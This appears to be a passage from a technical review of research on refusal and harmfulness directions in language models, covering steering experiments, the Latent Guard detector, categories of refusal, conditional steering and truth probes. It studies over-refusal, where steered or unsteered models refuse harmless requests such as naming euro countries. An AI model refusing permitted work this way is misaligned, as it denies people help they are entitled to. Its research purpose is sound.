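Zhao and colleagues therefore designed a test in which recognising harm and refusing lead to opposite answers. They give the model a user's request, ask "Could this user prompt cause harm?", and tell it to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. In ordinary chat, a word like "Certainly" begins a helpful reply and a word like "No" begins a refusal. A vector that makes a request seem more harmful should therefore push the answer towards "Certainly", while a vector that only produces the language of refusal should push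 it towards "No".

Zhao and colleagues' slides illustrate the test with a request to make a cake and a request to make a bomb:

| Request | No steering | Harmfulness direction | Refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make a cake | "No" | "Certainly" (added) | "No" (added) |
| Make a bomb | "Certainly" | "No" (subtracted) | "No" (added) |

Adding the harmfulness direction makes the model refuse an ordinary harmless request, but answer "Certainly" when asked whether that request could cause harm. A change in how harmful the request seems to the model explains both responses. They are hard to explain as a fixed boost to particular words, because boosting refusal words would explain only the refusal, and boosting agreement words would explain only the "Certainly".

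The cake question is not very informative about the refusal direction, because the answer was already "No" and a vector that did nothing would give the same result. The bomb question is a better test. If the refusal direction worked by making requests seem more harmful, adding it should have made "Certainly" more likely, but the answer changed to "No".

Zhao and colleagues conclude that steering with the refusal direction tends to leave the model's judgement of harm unchanged. In the bomb case, however, the model's answer did change, and the answer is the only measure of judgement in this test. Most likely the vector forced a negative word regardless of what the model had computed about harm, in which case the "No" is not evidence of its judgement. The experiment shows that the refusal direction does not act mainly by raising perceived harm, but it cannot show that the judgement stayed the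 same.

A reader of their online summary raised a related objection, that the steered model's "No" answers the question, whereas refusing means declining to answer. Zhao and colleagues replied that the "refusal rate" they plot for this test is the rate of "No", and that "refusal direction" is mainly a name for what the vector does. They said that without the instruction to choose between two words, the steered model sometimes declines and sometimes says something like "No". So it is unclear whether the vector represents a decision to decline or a family of words that usually go with declining.

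### How separate the two directions are

In Llama 2, the harmfulness and refusal directions have a cosine similarity of about 0.1, so only about 1% of one vector's squared length lies along the other.

The low figure is weaker evidence of two concepts than it looks, because the vectors come from different tokens. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) measured how many dimensions the activations effectively use at each kind of token in four models. They used between 8 and 15 at the template token just before the reply. At tokens within the text, they used more than 33 in the three models with a reported comparison. A direction from the few dimensions used at the template token will tend to be nearly at right angles to a direction from the text, whatever the two represent. Reblitz-Richardson makes this point about moral content and the decision to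 refuse, and it applies equally to harm.

The similarity between the harm and refusal directions also depends on the layer. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, computed both directions at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B, using 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts. The similarity peaked around layer 12 of 32 and fell through layers 20 to 28. They also computed a second pair of directions from the model's replies. For refusal, they compared refusals with compliant replies to harmful prompts, which holds the harmfulness of the request fixed, for the reason shown in the three-axis example. At layer 12, all four directions lay close to a single axis. At layer 27, the two harm directions still resembled each other, as did the two refusal directions, but harm and refusal were nearly at right angles. The agreement between the two pairs is good evidence that the separation in late layers is real.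 Chua and colleagues found the same structure in five model families.

Steering usually works best in the middle layers. A vector chosen there for its effect on refusal may therefore also encode a good deal about whether a request is harmful, even if the model separates harmfulness from refusal in later layers.

### What triggers refusal

If harm and refusal are separate, something must carry information from one to the other. Reblitz-Richardson tested what refusal depends on in OLMo-3-7B, using 42 matched pairs of requests. The experiment swapped the part of the activation that lies in a chosen set of directions between the two requests in each pair, and measured how far the model's tendency to refuse followed the swap. The directions came from three datasets of moral and neutral text. As more directions were added, the swap had a growing effect on the model's moral judgements, but its effect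 on refusal levelled off at that of a single harm direction. About three-quarters of what influenced refusal lay outside the moral directions.

OLMo-3 therefore seems to refuse based on a fairly narrow signal of harm rather than a broad assessment of right and wrong. Refusal in Llama-3.1-8B responded to moral content more broadly, while the sample for Qwen2.5-7B was too small to show which pattern it follows. GPT-OSS-20B, which writes out its reasoning before replying, also responded to harm, but that reasoning could lead it to refuse or to comply.

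Wording alone can supply part of what a refusal vector adds, which is one way a harmless request with alarming vocabulary can lead to over-refusal. In *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026), inserting harm-related wording into a text moved activations along the refusal direction in eight models. Adding 1.5 times the average shift to the original text's activations raised refusal by 0.04 to 0.39 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the same relative addition can have about ten times as much effect in one model as in another. Half that amount always had a smaller effect, and random directions of the same length raised refusal by at most 0.02.

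### A safeguard that reads the harm signal

Zhao and colleagues used the clusters at the end of the request to build a detector, Latent Guard. It classifies a request as harmful or harmless by which cluster the model's activation falls into, regardless of whether the model is about to refuse. A developer could use it to stop a reply to a harmful request, or to let through a harmless request that the model would have refused.

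Zhao and colleagues compared Latent Guard with Llama Guard 3 8B, a separate model trained to classify unsafe content. On harmful requests reworded to be persuasive, Latent Guard reached 75% accuracy using Qwen2's activations, against 17.8% for Llama Guard. It also did well on harmless requests that the models had wrongly refused. Zhao and colleagues describe it as comparable to Llama Guard or better across the different kinds of disguised request.

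Every request in that test was harmful, so the 75% is a detection rate, and a detector that flagged everything would score 100%. The results on wrongly refused requests show that this detector does not simply flag everything, but most requests in daily use are harmless. Suppose 100 of every 100,000 requests are harmful, and a detector catches 75% of those and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. It would catch 75 harmful requests and raise 1,998 false alarms, about 27 for each harmful request caught. The false-alarm rate on everyday requests therefore matters at least as much as the detection rate.

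A detector that reads only the request also misses harm that shows up later. Chua and colleagues found that for some disguised requests, the harm signal was weak or absent at the end of the prompt but present once the model was writing a harmful reply. A detector that also read the reply could catch some of these cases, but only after the model had started to answer.

### Whether the clusters show what a model believes

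Zhao and colleagues define a model's belief about harm as the position of an activation relative to the two clusters. On this definition, a model can refuse a request that it "believes" to be harmless. As further evidence for the term, they report that the signal at the end of the request barely changed after models were fine-tuned to accept harmful instructions.

The reply inversion test is the best support for this interpretation, because it shows that changing the signal changes the model's answers about harm. The clusters alone are much weaker evidence, because even an activation nearly halfway between them is assigned to the closer one. If the harmless cluster is centred on 0 and the harmful one on 10, a request at 5.1 counts as harmful just as a request at 10 does, although it would be odd to attribute the same belief to the model in both cases.

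The clusters may also reflect something simpler than harm, such as the last token of each request. The activation at that token carries information about the token itself, and requests in harmful and harmless datasets may tend to end in different words or punctuation. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) found that the identity of the last token explained where requests fell along the harm direction in 71 of 75 training runs. It did not explain everything, because among requests that ended in the same token, models trained on the same data recipe still largely agreed on which ones scored higher, with a correlation of 0.74 after correction. But neither result shows that the remaining signal is harm rather than topic or vocabulary. The evidence from fine-tuning has the same weakness, because a signal that tracked wording would also survive training that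 changed only how the model replies.

The model may also judge different kinds of harmful request differently, although the word "belief" suggests a single judgement. Zhao and colleagues found that harmfulness directions vary between categories of risk, while refusal directions are more consistent. *Harmfulness directions in Olmo*, which followed Olmo 3 7B through training, similarly found that the directions for different kinds of harm occupied a shared space but never merged into one. The harmfulness direction in the steering experiments is therefore an average over categories and could fit some of them badly.

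The evidence supports the more modest claim that these models hold information related to harm that is partly separate from refusal and can affect what they say about harm. To test belief more directly, researchers could ask a model whether each harmless request it refuses could cause harm, and check whether its answers agree with the clusters. They would also need to match the last tokens of the requests.

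### How a refusal vector acts inside the network

After an experimenter adds a refusal vector at one layer, the later layers have to turn it into a refusal, which they could do through attention in two ways. Each attention head computes scores, which determine how much each token draws on every earlier one, and values, which determine what it takes from them. The vector might change the scores, perhaps so that tokens draw more on the alarming words in a request, or it might change only the values.

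Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, found that it mostly changes the content. Their reasoning is easiest to follow if we ignore the rescaling of activations inside each layer. The output of one head at token $i$ is

$$o_i = \sum_j A_{ij} W h_j, \qquad \sum_j A_{ij} = 1$$

where $A_{ij}$ is the attention score from token $i$ to token $j$, $h_j$ is the activation at token $j$, and $W$ is the matrix that turns an activation into the head's output. If steering adds $\alpha v$ to every activation and the scores stay the same, then

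$$o_i' = \sum_j A_{ij} W (h_j + \alpha v) = o_i + \alpha W v$$

The head adds the same vector, $\alpha W v$, whatever the text says and wherever the head is attending.

To see how much the scores matter in practice, Cheng and colleagues ran each model without steering, saved all its attention scores, and then ran it with steering while forcing it to use the saved scores. They repeated this for every new token of the reply. In other runs they froze the values instead, or cancelled the vector's direct effect on the MLPs, the parts of each layer that process each token separately. The table shows the share of 100 harmless requests that the steered models refused:

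| Effect of steering blocked | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 97% | 98% |
| On attention scores | 97% | 86% | 93% |
| On attention values | 43% | 1% | 51% |
| Direct effect on MLPs | 71% | 47% | 38% |

Freezing the attention scores reduced the steering effect by 8.83%, and freezing the values reduced it by 64%, averaged over the three models and over steering both towards and away from refusal. Steering for refusal therefore works largely by feeding the same content into the network at every token, and depends little on changing what the model attends to.

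This may depend on how the vector is applied. Cheng and colleagues added it at every token, so the attention scores drop out of the equation. A vector added at a single token $j$ would contribute $A_{ij}\,\alpha W v$, so its effect on later tokens would depend on how much they attended to $j$. Their experiments also cover only refusal and only one steering layer per model.

The effect of steering passes through a small part of the network. Cheng and colleagues divided each model into connections between components and ranked these by their influence on the steered reply. About 10% of the connections after the steering layer were enough to recover 85% of the effect, and the rest had almost none by themselves. In Gemma and Llama, they compared the difference in means with two vectors learned by training. The three vectors had cosine similarities of only 0.10 to 0.42, but the connections that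 carried their effects overlapped by about 90% or more. The connections found for one vector also carried the effects of the others.

This complicates the case for several independent refusal mechanisms, because two vectors can look quite different and still act through the same mechanism. Cheng and colleagues did not test the representationally independent directions, which Wollschläger and colleagues had selected because they did not interact, so those directions may still act through different mechanisms.

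Refusal vectors also work with most of their entries removed. Cheng and colleagues scored each entry by how strongly it influenced the steered reply and set the lowest-scoring ones to zero. The vectors kept most of their effect with about 85% of their entries removed in Gemma, 88% in Qwen and 96% in Llama. Some of this is unsurprising, because removing the smallest entries worked nearly as well up to about 80%, and even random removal did little damage up to about 40%. The remaining entries could still mix harm with refusal, because the individual coordinates of a real model do not correspond to concepts as the axes of the toy example do.

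Cheng and colleagues found signs of such a mixture. They took the vector $Wv$ that a head adds under steering and listed the output words it promotes most. For one head in Gemma, these included "prohibition" and "forbidding", and for another, "wouldn" and "isn", the beginnings of negative contractions. The lists for two other heads included words related to harm, "malignant" and "subversive" respectively. These words suggest that the vector contains both harm and refusal, as we would expect from their overlap in the middle layers. We can't tell how much of each it contains, because the published words are a selection from each head's top 20. The choice of token may also contribute to the mixture. The best vector for Gemma came from the last token of the template, where Zhao and colleagues found mainly refusal, but the best vectors for Llama and Qwen came from four and eight tokens before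 the reply.

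## Different reasons for refusing

A chat model may decline to help with a burglary, to say who wrote a novel that does not exist, or to translate "this paragraph" when the user has not supplied one. All three replies may begin with an apology, but the first request is harmful, the second asks for something the model doesn't know, and the third leaves out the text to translate. Of these three kinds of request, Arditi and colleagues used only harmful ones to derive their refusal direction. If the other kinds of refusal use the same direction, a vector meant to make a model safer will also make it less willing to answer hard or vague questions.

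### Eleven categories of request

Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, computed a separate refusal direction for each of 11 categories of request. Six categories concern safety or policy, including hate speech, help with crimes and professional advice the model is not qualified to give. Two cover things a text-based assistant cannot do, such as transcribing a recording or answering "Why did you hit me?" as though it had a body. Another two cover requests that are incomplete or too ambiguous to answer. The last comes from XSTest, a test for over-refusal that mixes unsafe requests with harmless ones in similar wording.

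Each direction is the difference between the mean activations for 32 requests that call for refusal and 32 harmless ones, taken at a template token just before the reply. In Gemma 2 9B, two of these directions typically had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6. The similarity was 0.92 between the directions for hate speech and help with crimes, while the direction for incomplete requests had a similarity of 0.42 with the one for hate speech and −0.06 with the one for XSTest. The directions fell into two clusters, one for safety and policy and the other for capability and missing information. Sampling noise explains little of the difference between categories, because directions from fresh samples of the same category had an average similarity above 0.95.

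For ten of the 11 directions, the harmless requests being subtracted come from the same pool, which makes these directions similar whatever the categories have in common. A similarity of 0.5 can therefore arise even if the categories don't share a large component. Suppose the averages for two unrelated categories and for the harmless pool are all equally far apart, forming an equilateral triangle. Both differences start at the harmless corner, so the angle between them is 60 degrees and their cosine similarity is 0.5.

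The harmless pool also comes from a single dataset, WildGuardMix, while most of the requests that call for refusal come from other datasets. Most of the directions can therefore pick up differences in style between datasets. The exceptions are the general safety direction, which uses WildGuardMix on both sides, and the XSTest direction, which uses XSTest on both sides. These two have similarities of −0.06 to 0.31 with the four directions outside safety, while the other five safety directions have similarities of 0.33 to 0.72 with the same four. Some of that gap may come from what the requests are about, but a difference between datasets would produce the same pattern. Safety refusals and other refusals may therefore overlap less than the typical figures suggest. Safety refusals seem to have a good deal in common with one another, since the WildGuardMix and XSTest directions have a similarity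 of 0.63 even though they share no harmless requests.

Joad and colleagues label the XSTest category "over-refusal", but they computed its direction by comparing unsafe requests that the model refused with harmless ones that it answered. In a separate test, they isolated wrongful refusal by comparing harmless requests that Gemma refused with harmless ones that it answered. The resulting direction had a similarity of only about 0.10 with the usual contrast between refused harmful requests and answered harmless ones, which is unsurprising if that contrast mostly reflects harm. But its similarity with the difference between refused and answered harmful requests, which also holds harm fixed, was only about 0.28. In the three-axis example, the two comparisons that hold harm fixed would give the same refusal axis. Gemma therefore seems to represent wrongful refusals differently from justified ones,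 although the harmless requests it refuses are probably not typical.

### Steering strength and over-refusal

Joad and colleagues steered each model on 200 requests, half of which called for refusal. At the strength used for their main comparison, every direction made Gemma refuse at least 92% of the requests it should have refused and at least 93% of the harmless ones. They conclude that the directions act like a single control knob, with nearly the same trade-off between refusal and over-refusal. These figures are poor evidence for that, because any two vectors that make a model refuse almost everything will have similar refusal rates.

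The results at lower strengths are more useful. The table gives the share of requests that Gemma refused, first for those it should refuse and then for harmless ones:

| Direction from | α = 10 | α = 30 | α = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that treat the model as human | 0.95 / 0.24 | 0.95 / 0.38 | 1.00 / 0.66 |
| Incomplete requests | 0.94 / 0.20 | 0.92 / 0.38 | 0.94 / 0.47 |
| Help with crimes | 0.95 / 0.22 | 0.98 / 0.66 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
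| Unqualified advice | 0.94 / 0.29 | 0.98 / 0.82 | 1.00 / 1.00 |

At α = 30, the four capability and missing-information directions gave over-refusal rates of 0.38 to 0.40, and the seven others gave 0.56 to 0.82. All 11 kept the refusal rate above 0.9 on requests that should be refused. The non-safety directions may only be weaker at the same α, rather than more selective. The direction for help with crimes reached 0.98 refusal and 0.66 over-refusal at α = 30, and the direction for questions that treat the model as human reached 1.00 and 0.66 at α = 60. So in Gemma these two directions have about the same trade-off but need different strengths. This supports the idea that the directions act as a single knob better than the main comparison does.

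Llama 3 8B fits the idea less well. Without steering, it refused 44% of the requests it should refuse and 26% of the harmless ones. At α = 1, it refused 56% to 60% of the requests it should refuse when steered with the safety directions or the XSTest direction, and 46% to 55% with the four others. Refusal of harmless requests was 30% to 34% in both groups, so at this modest strength the safety directions produced more correct refusals than the four others for the same level of over-refusal.

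These rates do not describe ordinary use, because Joad and colleagues chose test requests so that the models had originally refused half of the harmful ones and half of the harmless ones. They therefore give the unsteered rates as 0.5, but Llama's were 0.44 and 0.26 when it was run again. Gemma's probably differ from 0.5 too, because otherwise adding a refusal vector at α = 10 would have halved its over-refusal.

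### The reason given for refusing

The directions differ most clearly in what the steered model says. When asked how to steal money from an old lady, Gemma steered with the direction for questions that treat the model as human replied that it was an AI and could not steal. With the direction for incomplete requests, it replied that it did not understand. Joad and colleagues used a language model to classify replies to 25 harmful requests for each direction. In Gemma, the directions for unsupported requests and for questions that treat the model as human produced replies about capability every time, and the direction for incomplete requests produced replies that the wording was unclear 76% of the time. The safety directions mostly produced replies about harm or ethics.

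This control over wording is weaker in the other two models. With the direction for questions that treat the model as human, safety was still the most common reason given by both Llama (48%) and Qwen (64%). The direction for incomplete requests usually failed to make Qwen refuse. Every test request was harmful, so safety was a fitting reason to refuse whichever direction was used.

The categories also differ in topic, so a direction might encode the topic of its requests rather than the reason for refusing them. Joad and colleagues labelled the requests by topic and found that every category covered many topics. They then rewrote each set of 32 requests to keep the topic but invite a different kind of refusal, recomputed the direction, and steered Gemma with it. When they rewrote safety requests as requests beyond the model's abilities, steering raised the number of replies citing inability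 from 6 to 26 out of 50. For the other five rewrites, the number of replies giving the intended reason changed by between −3 and +7. Joad and colleagues conclude that the directions mainly track the reason for refusing, but only one of the six rewrites strongly supports that conclusion. The baseline figures also come from the unsteered model, so the test does not compare the recomputed directions with the original ones.

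Removing the safety direction suppressed most safety refusals but left many refusals of other kinds, which therefore depend partly on something else.

### Shared and specific features

Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to look for the source of the common effect. They measured how often each feature was active on harmful requests that the model refused and on harmless requests that it answered, then ranked the features by the difference. They applied the autoencoders to ordinary activations rather than to a steering vector, which avoids the main problem that Mayne and colleagues found. Steering with the average direction of the ten top-ranked features again raised both refusal and over-refusal, while random sets of features had a much weaker effect.

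They next took the 1,000 top-ranked features, out of 16,384, for each category and report that between 878 and 893 were common to all 11 lists at each of three layers. These figures are too high, because a feature on all 11 lists must also be on any two of them, and the two lists that overlap least share only 787, 767 and 731 features at those layers. The lists still overlap heavily, partly because every category is compared with the same harmless pool, and a feature that is rare in that pool can rank high for many categories.

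Other features appear for only one or a few categories. Some features for unsupported requests respond to requests for drawings or audio translation, and some for crime respond to requests for instructions. GPT-4 named each feature from the 20 prompts that activated it most, so the names depend on the dataset. For example, it labelled one feature as harmful public communications on the combined data and as unsupported formats on a dataset about capability. This feature may respond to something both kinds of request share, such as asking for a particular kind of document.

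On this account, each refusal direction is a different mixture of common refusal features and features for a particular subject or style. This would explain how directions with modest cosine similarity can all cause refusal but produce differently worded refusals. Similarly, Cheng and colleagues found that refusal vectors that looked quite different acted through nearly the same connections in the model.

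### Lack of knowledge and lack of permission

Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, give each kind of refusal its own harmless comparison, which avoids the problem of a shared pool. Their dataset has 213 sets of four requests that keep nearly the same wording. One set asks how to find the phone number of:

| | Should refuse | Can answer |
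|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | A character in an invented novel | The Library of Congress |
| Safety | A named neighbour in the user's building | The building's management office |

They began with 600 generated pairs, filtered them for quality and matching, and kept only the sets on which all six of their models refused both requests in the left column and answered both in the right. The models were Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, plus a version of each that they had trained further, first on knowledge-based refusal and then on safety-based refusal.

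For each type, they computed a difference in means at the last token of the prompt. The two directions were most alike at a layer between a quarter and halfway through each model, where their cosine similarity was 0.70 to 0.79. In two newer models, the similarity was 0.78 (Qwen3.5 9B) and 0.72 (Gemma 3 12B).

Son and colleagues also report that a "common component" makes up 0.92 to 0.95 of each direction. This sounds like further evidence, but it is the same result in another form. Let $a$ and $b$ be the two directions, scaled to length one, with cosine similarity $c$. The common direction is defined as the one halfway between them, and the part of $a$ that lies along it has length

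$$a \cdot \frac{a+b}{\lVert a+b\rVert} = \frac{1+c}{\sqrt{2+2c}} = \sqrt{\frac{1+c}{2}}$$

Similarities of 0.70 and 0.79 between the two refusal directions give similarities of 0.92 and 0.95 between each direction and the line halfway between them. Two unrelated directions, with $c = 0$, would still give 0.71, because the line halfway between two vectors at right angles is 45 degrees from each. The remaining "type-specific" part has length $\sqrt{(1-c)/2}$, which accounts for the reported 0.32 to 0.39. A separate test with probes is more informative. A probe distinguishing refused requests from answerable ones exceeded its shuffled-label baseline by about 0.45 AUROC, while a probe distinguishing the two kinds of refusal exceeded its own baseline by only about 0.11.

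The high similarity may still be partly due to how the comparisons were built. In the phone-number example, both refused requests concern an individual and both answerable ones concern an institution. Son and colleagues told the model that wrote the controls to prefer public institutions and official sources for both types, so both directions could include the shift from institution to individual. They checked that shared wording does not explain the similarity between the refused requests, since the controls share the same wording and were even more alike. But the controls would also be more alike if both sets had converged on institutions.

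### Why a probe transfers better one way

Probe transfer can be asymmetric, unlike cosine similarity. Son and colleagues found that a probe trained on safety-based refusals classified 80% to 86% of the knowledge requests correctly. A probe trained on knowledge-based refusals classified only 58% to 63% of the safety requests correctly, where guessing would give 50%. The gap appeared in every model and remained when they reversed the order of training on the two kinds of refusal.

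They infer that safety-based refusal relies more heavily on the shared component. A simpler explanation is that a probe trained on knowledge-based refusals relies mostly on the invented names in those requests. Suppose activations have one coordinate, $x$, for refusal and another, $y$, for unfamiliar names. Answerable requests of both types are at (0,0), safety-based refusals at (1,0) and knowledge-based refusals at (1,3). A probe trained on the safety examples uses only $x$ and classifies every knowledge request correctly. A probe trained on the knowledge examples scores requests by $x + 3y$, with a threshold of 5, halfway between the scores for answerable requests (0) and knowledge-based refusals (10). Safety-based refusals score only 1, so this probe classifies every safety request as answerable and gets half of them right.

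In this example, the refusal coordinate matters equally for both types of refusal. The knowledge probe fails because it gives most weight to the names and sets its threshold accordingly. It still scores every safety-based refusal above every answerable safety request, so its AUROC would be 1. Reporting AUROC for the real probes would show how much of the asymmetry comes from a misplaced threshold.

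Son and colleagues also compared the directions across layers and concluded that whether a model refuses is determined before the reason for refusing. The part specific to knowledge-based refusal grew sharply in the last few layers. When they translated the final directions into output words, the common direction favoured words such as "sorry", and the difference between the two directions separated "presently" from "illegal" and "privacy". These words suggest that the two kinds of refusal differ in phrasing in the late layers. The timing is less certain, because the measure depends on the length of the activations, which usually grows in later layers, and the probes already transferred unequally in early layers.

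Adding either direction increased refusal greatly in the further-trained Llama, moderately in Qwen and slightly in Gemma. Similar directions therefore do not guarantee similar control over refusal. Steering towards "I don't know" raises separate questions about what the model knows.

### Ambiguous questions and a much lower similarity

In *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026) compared harmful requests, questions about invented things, and ambiguous questions. For example, it is ambiguous to ask when the film *Casino Royale* came out, since more than one film has that title. They computed each direction from 64 pairs with a shared template, such as a question about a real novel and one about an invented novel.

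In Qwen3 4B, the most effective directions had cosine similarities of 0.19 for knowledge and safety, 0.16 for ambiguity and knowledge, and 0.09 for ambiguity and safety. These are above chance in a space of 2,560 dimensions, but far below the 0.70 to 0.79 that Son and colleagues found. The gap may be partly because each Qwen3 vector came from its own best layer, between 17 and 20, but the examples probably matter more. The two prompts in each Qwen3 pair share a template, but the three kinds of pair have little in common with one another, and a harmful request about lock-picking can be paired with a harmless one about meal planning. In Son and colleagues' quadruples, the prompts for the two kinds of refusal share a subject and wording, and their controls resemble each other. The two studies also used different models, so neither range is a general measure of how much knowledge-based and safety-based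 refusal overlap.

Although the directions had low similarity, steering with the knowledge or safety direction changed how often the model declined all three kinds of question. The ambiguity direction affected knowledge questions but not safety refusals. In one example, steering away from safety refusals led the model to invent an actress for a film character it had previously said it did not recall. Weakening safety refusals to reduce over-refusal could therefore also produce more made-up answers.

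Itai and colleagues also found that their matched pairs gave stronger steering than pairs drawn from unrelated datasets, but they measured this on new pairs built from the same kinds of template, which favoured their method.

### Refusal on instruction

A model may also refuse because someone has told it to. Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, compare safety-based refusal with refusal under an instruction to decline every request, including a harmless one to explain nuclear fission and fusion. They ask how many directions control each kind. Instead of one vector, they add a combination of $k$ vectors,

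$$h \leftarrow h + \sum_{i=1}^{k} \alpha_i v_i$$

and call a behaviour $t$-dimensional if control improves up to $k = t$ and then levels off. They tested one, two, three and five dimensions in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 3B.

One dimension was enough for safety-based refusal, and adding more helped little. In removal tests, refusal on instruction depended little on the safety directions, and even five directions derived for general refusal could not control it cleanly. Wang and colleagues conclude that refusal in general contexts has a much richer geometry.

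The two settings also differ in how the pairs were built. The safety pairs were harmful and harmless prompts, with activations taken at the last token of the prompt, before the model replied. The general-refusal pairs were a refusing and a complying reply to the same harmless question, with activations taken at the last token of the reply. By then the refusal was complete, so the activation may reflect what the model has just written more than what would make it refuse. The failure with five directions from that position does not rule out a single direction from another position that would work. A fairer comparison would take activations at the end of the prompt in both settings and build the general-refusal pairs from the same harmless questions with and without the instruction to refuse.

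The safety directions had a weak effect on refusals the model was instructed to give. This is better evidence, because the same directions did control safety-based refusal. It suggests that an instruction can cause a refusal largely without involving the model's response to harm. The study covers only two fairly small models, so the number of dimensions could differ in others.

### Adding the vector only when a detector fires

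Steering seems a poor way to make a model safer, because every refusal direction also makes the model refuse more harmless requests. In *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024) show a steered model refusing to name two countries that use the euro. *PatchBench* (2026), a benchmark for the side effects of such interventions, found that constant refusal steering noticeably worsened performance on harmless prompts, even at a strength chosen to limit the damage.

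Lee and colleagues respond by using two vectors. A behaviour vector $v$ causes refusal, and a condition vector $c$ detects the requests that should trigger it:

$$h \leftarrow h + f(s)\,\alpha v, \qquad s = \cos(h, \mathrm{proj}_c h)$$

Here $\mathrm{proj}_c h$ is the part of the activation $h$ that lies along $c$. In practice, this projection also goes through a smooth squashing function. The function $f$ is 1 if the score $s$ is on the chosen side of a threshold and 0 otherwise, so a request that does not trigger the detector gets no steering. The score is the absolute value of the cosine between $h$ and $c$, so it is the same whether the activation points along $c$ or against it. A search over the training examples picks the threshold, the layer and which side counts as harmful. In Hermes 2 Pro, the detector fires when the score at layer 7 is below 0.048.

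The behaviour vector comes from 100 harmless instructions, each combined with 100 openings of a refusal or of a helpful reply. The condition vector comes from 4,050 harmful prompts and an equal number of ordinary instructions from Alpaca. Both are the main axis of variation in their examples rather than a difference in means. Lee and colleagues tested the combination on 450 new harmful requests and 500 new Alpaca instructions:

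| Model | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 Chat | 45.8% → 90.7% | 0.0% → 2.2% |
| OLMo SFT | 53.1% → 86.2% | 5.2% → 6.0% |
| Hermes 2 Pro | 19.3% → 83.3% | 1.0% → 2.4% |

The steered models refused harmful requests about as often as two Llama chat models with safety training, which refused 76.2% and 88.4% of them. The same refusal vector also works with conditions other than harm. With a condition vector for health questions, for example, it can make a model refuse everything else. The reason for refusing therefore depends on the condition vector. Conditional refusal worked better for hate speech, which is easy to tell from other subjects, than for legal opinions, which are closer to them in meaning.

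Over-refusal in the table is low partly because the test prompts are easy. Alpaca instructions are mostly ordinary tasks, far from anything harmful, and they also served as the harmless examples in training. A detector that had learned to recognise Alpaca's style would do just as well. Harmless requests that sound dangerous would be a harder test.

*Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) tests a different conditional method on such requests. On OR-Bench-hard, a set of harmless prompts that models often refuse, the unsteered model refused 32.5%. Conditional steering raised this to 46.3%, because the detector wrongly flagged 21% of the prompts and the vector made the model refuse nearly all of those. On XSTest's safe prompts, where the detector almost never fired, over-refusal stayed at 2.0%.

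In the same experiment, a fixed refusal message replaced the steering vector whenever the detector fired. Over-refusal on OR-Bench-hard was 47.5%, and attacks succeeded as often as with steering. Steering may therefore add little to a fixed refusal once a detector has flagged a request as harmful. It could still have the advantage of fitting the reply to the request, though the results of Joad and colleagues suggest that how well a vector controls the wording depends on the model.

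A softer version varies the strength of the steering instead of making an all-or-nothing decision. *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (2026) subtracts a neutral average from the activation, measures how far the result lies along the refusal direction, and adds a vector of that length, or nothing if the result points the other way. The method therefore steers borderline requests slightly toward refusal and clearly harmful ones strongly. But it also uses the refusal direction to detect harm, and *Which Words a Model Fears* showed that alarming words alone move activations along that direction, so the method could steer a harmless question about killing a frozen computer process toward refusal because of its wording.

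Any claim to have solved over-refusal should be backed by a refusal rate on harmless requests that are hard to tell from harmful ones. *Always Refuse* (Borah, Chebrolu and Jaidka, 2026), a student abstract at AAAI, reports that steering one 8-billion-parameter model raised its refusal rate on adversarial prompts by about 52% and cut successful attacks by about 40%. It also says the method avoids "collateral refusals on benign queries", but the abstract gives no refusal rate for any harmless requests.

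## What true and false statements encode

A truth direction separates a model's activations for true statements from those for false ones. To find one, researchers usually run the model on short statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Paris is in Australia", and record the activation at the last word or the full stop. They then take the difference between the mean activations for true and false statements, or train a linear probe. The model processes the statements without generating an answer.

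The difference between true and false statements can also reflect their topic. If most statements ending in "China" were true, for example, the difference would partly represent China. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) guards against this by sampling countries for the false statements at the same frequencies as they appear in the true ones.

Another problem is that researchers label statements by the facts, but the model may have learned something different or nothing at all. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that a probe with only two outputs must classify a statement as true or false even when the model has no information about it. If the model has some facts wrong, the "true" average will include statements that it treats as false.

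Other properties are almost impossible to separate from truth. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) lists several that a probe could learn instead, including "commonly believed", "accepted by the scientific community" and "true and expressed in the style of Wikipedia". A probe that had learned any of these would have scored well on the paper's datasets. Researchers can vary style fairly easily, but to separate truth from what informed people believe, they would need true statements that informed people reject, and they would have no reliable way to label them.

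### Text probability

True statements are usually more probable as text than false ones, so a truth direction might only measure how expected a sentence is. Marks and Tegmark tested this in 2023 with simple statements about cities, Spanish words and the sizes of numbers, together with negated versions of the first two. Adding "not" reverses the usual relationship between truth and probability. After "The city of Paris is not in", the country that LLaMA-2-70B finds most probable is France, which makes the sentence false. For that model, the correlations between truth and log probability were:

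| Statements | Affirmative | Negated |
|---|---|---|
| Cities and countries | 0.85 | −0.63 |
| Spanish words and their meanings | 0.95 | −0.89 |

Marks and Tegmark also trained probes on 10,000 pieces of ordinary text, each ending in either the most likely next token or the 100th most likely. These probes classified the affirmative Spanish statements accurately, but did worse than chance on datasets where true statements were less probable than false ones. Marks and Tegmark concluded that the models represent something about truth beyond how plausible the text is.

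Probes trained on statements together with their opposites transferred better to other datasets. Adding negated city statements to the affirmative ones mainly improved accuracy on negated Spanish statements. This is because text probability is higher for true statements in one half of the training data and for false statements in the other, so its contribution to the difference in means largely cancels. Adding "x is smaller than y" to "x is larger than y" also helped, although neither looks much like the other test sets. When the training data contains only "x is larger than y", the true statements are exactly those whose first number is larger, so training can't separate the two properties.

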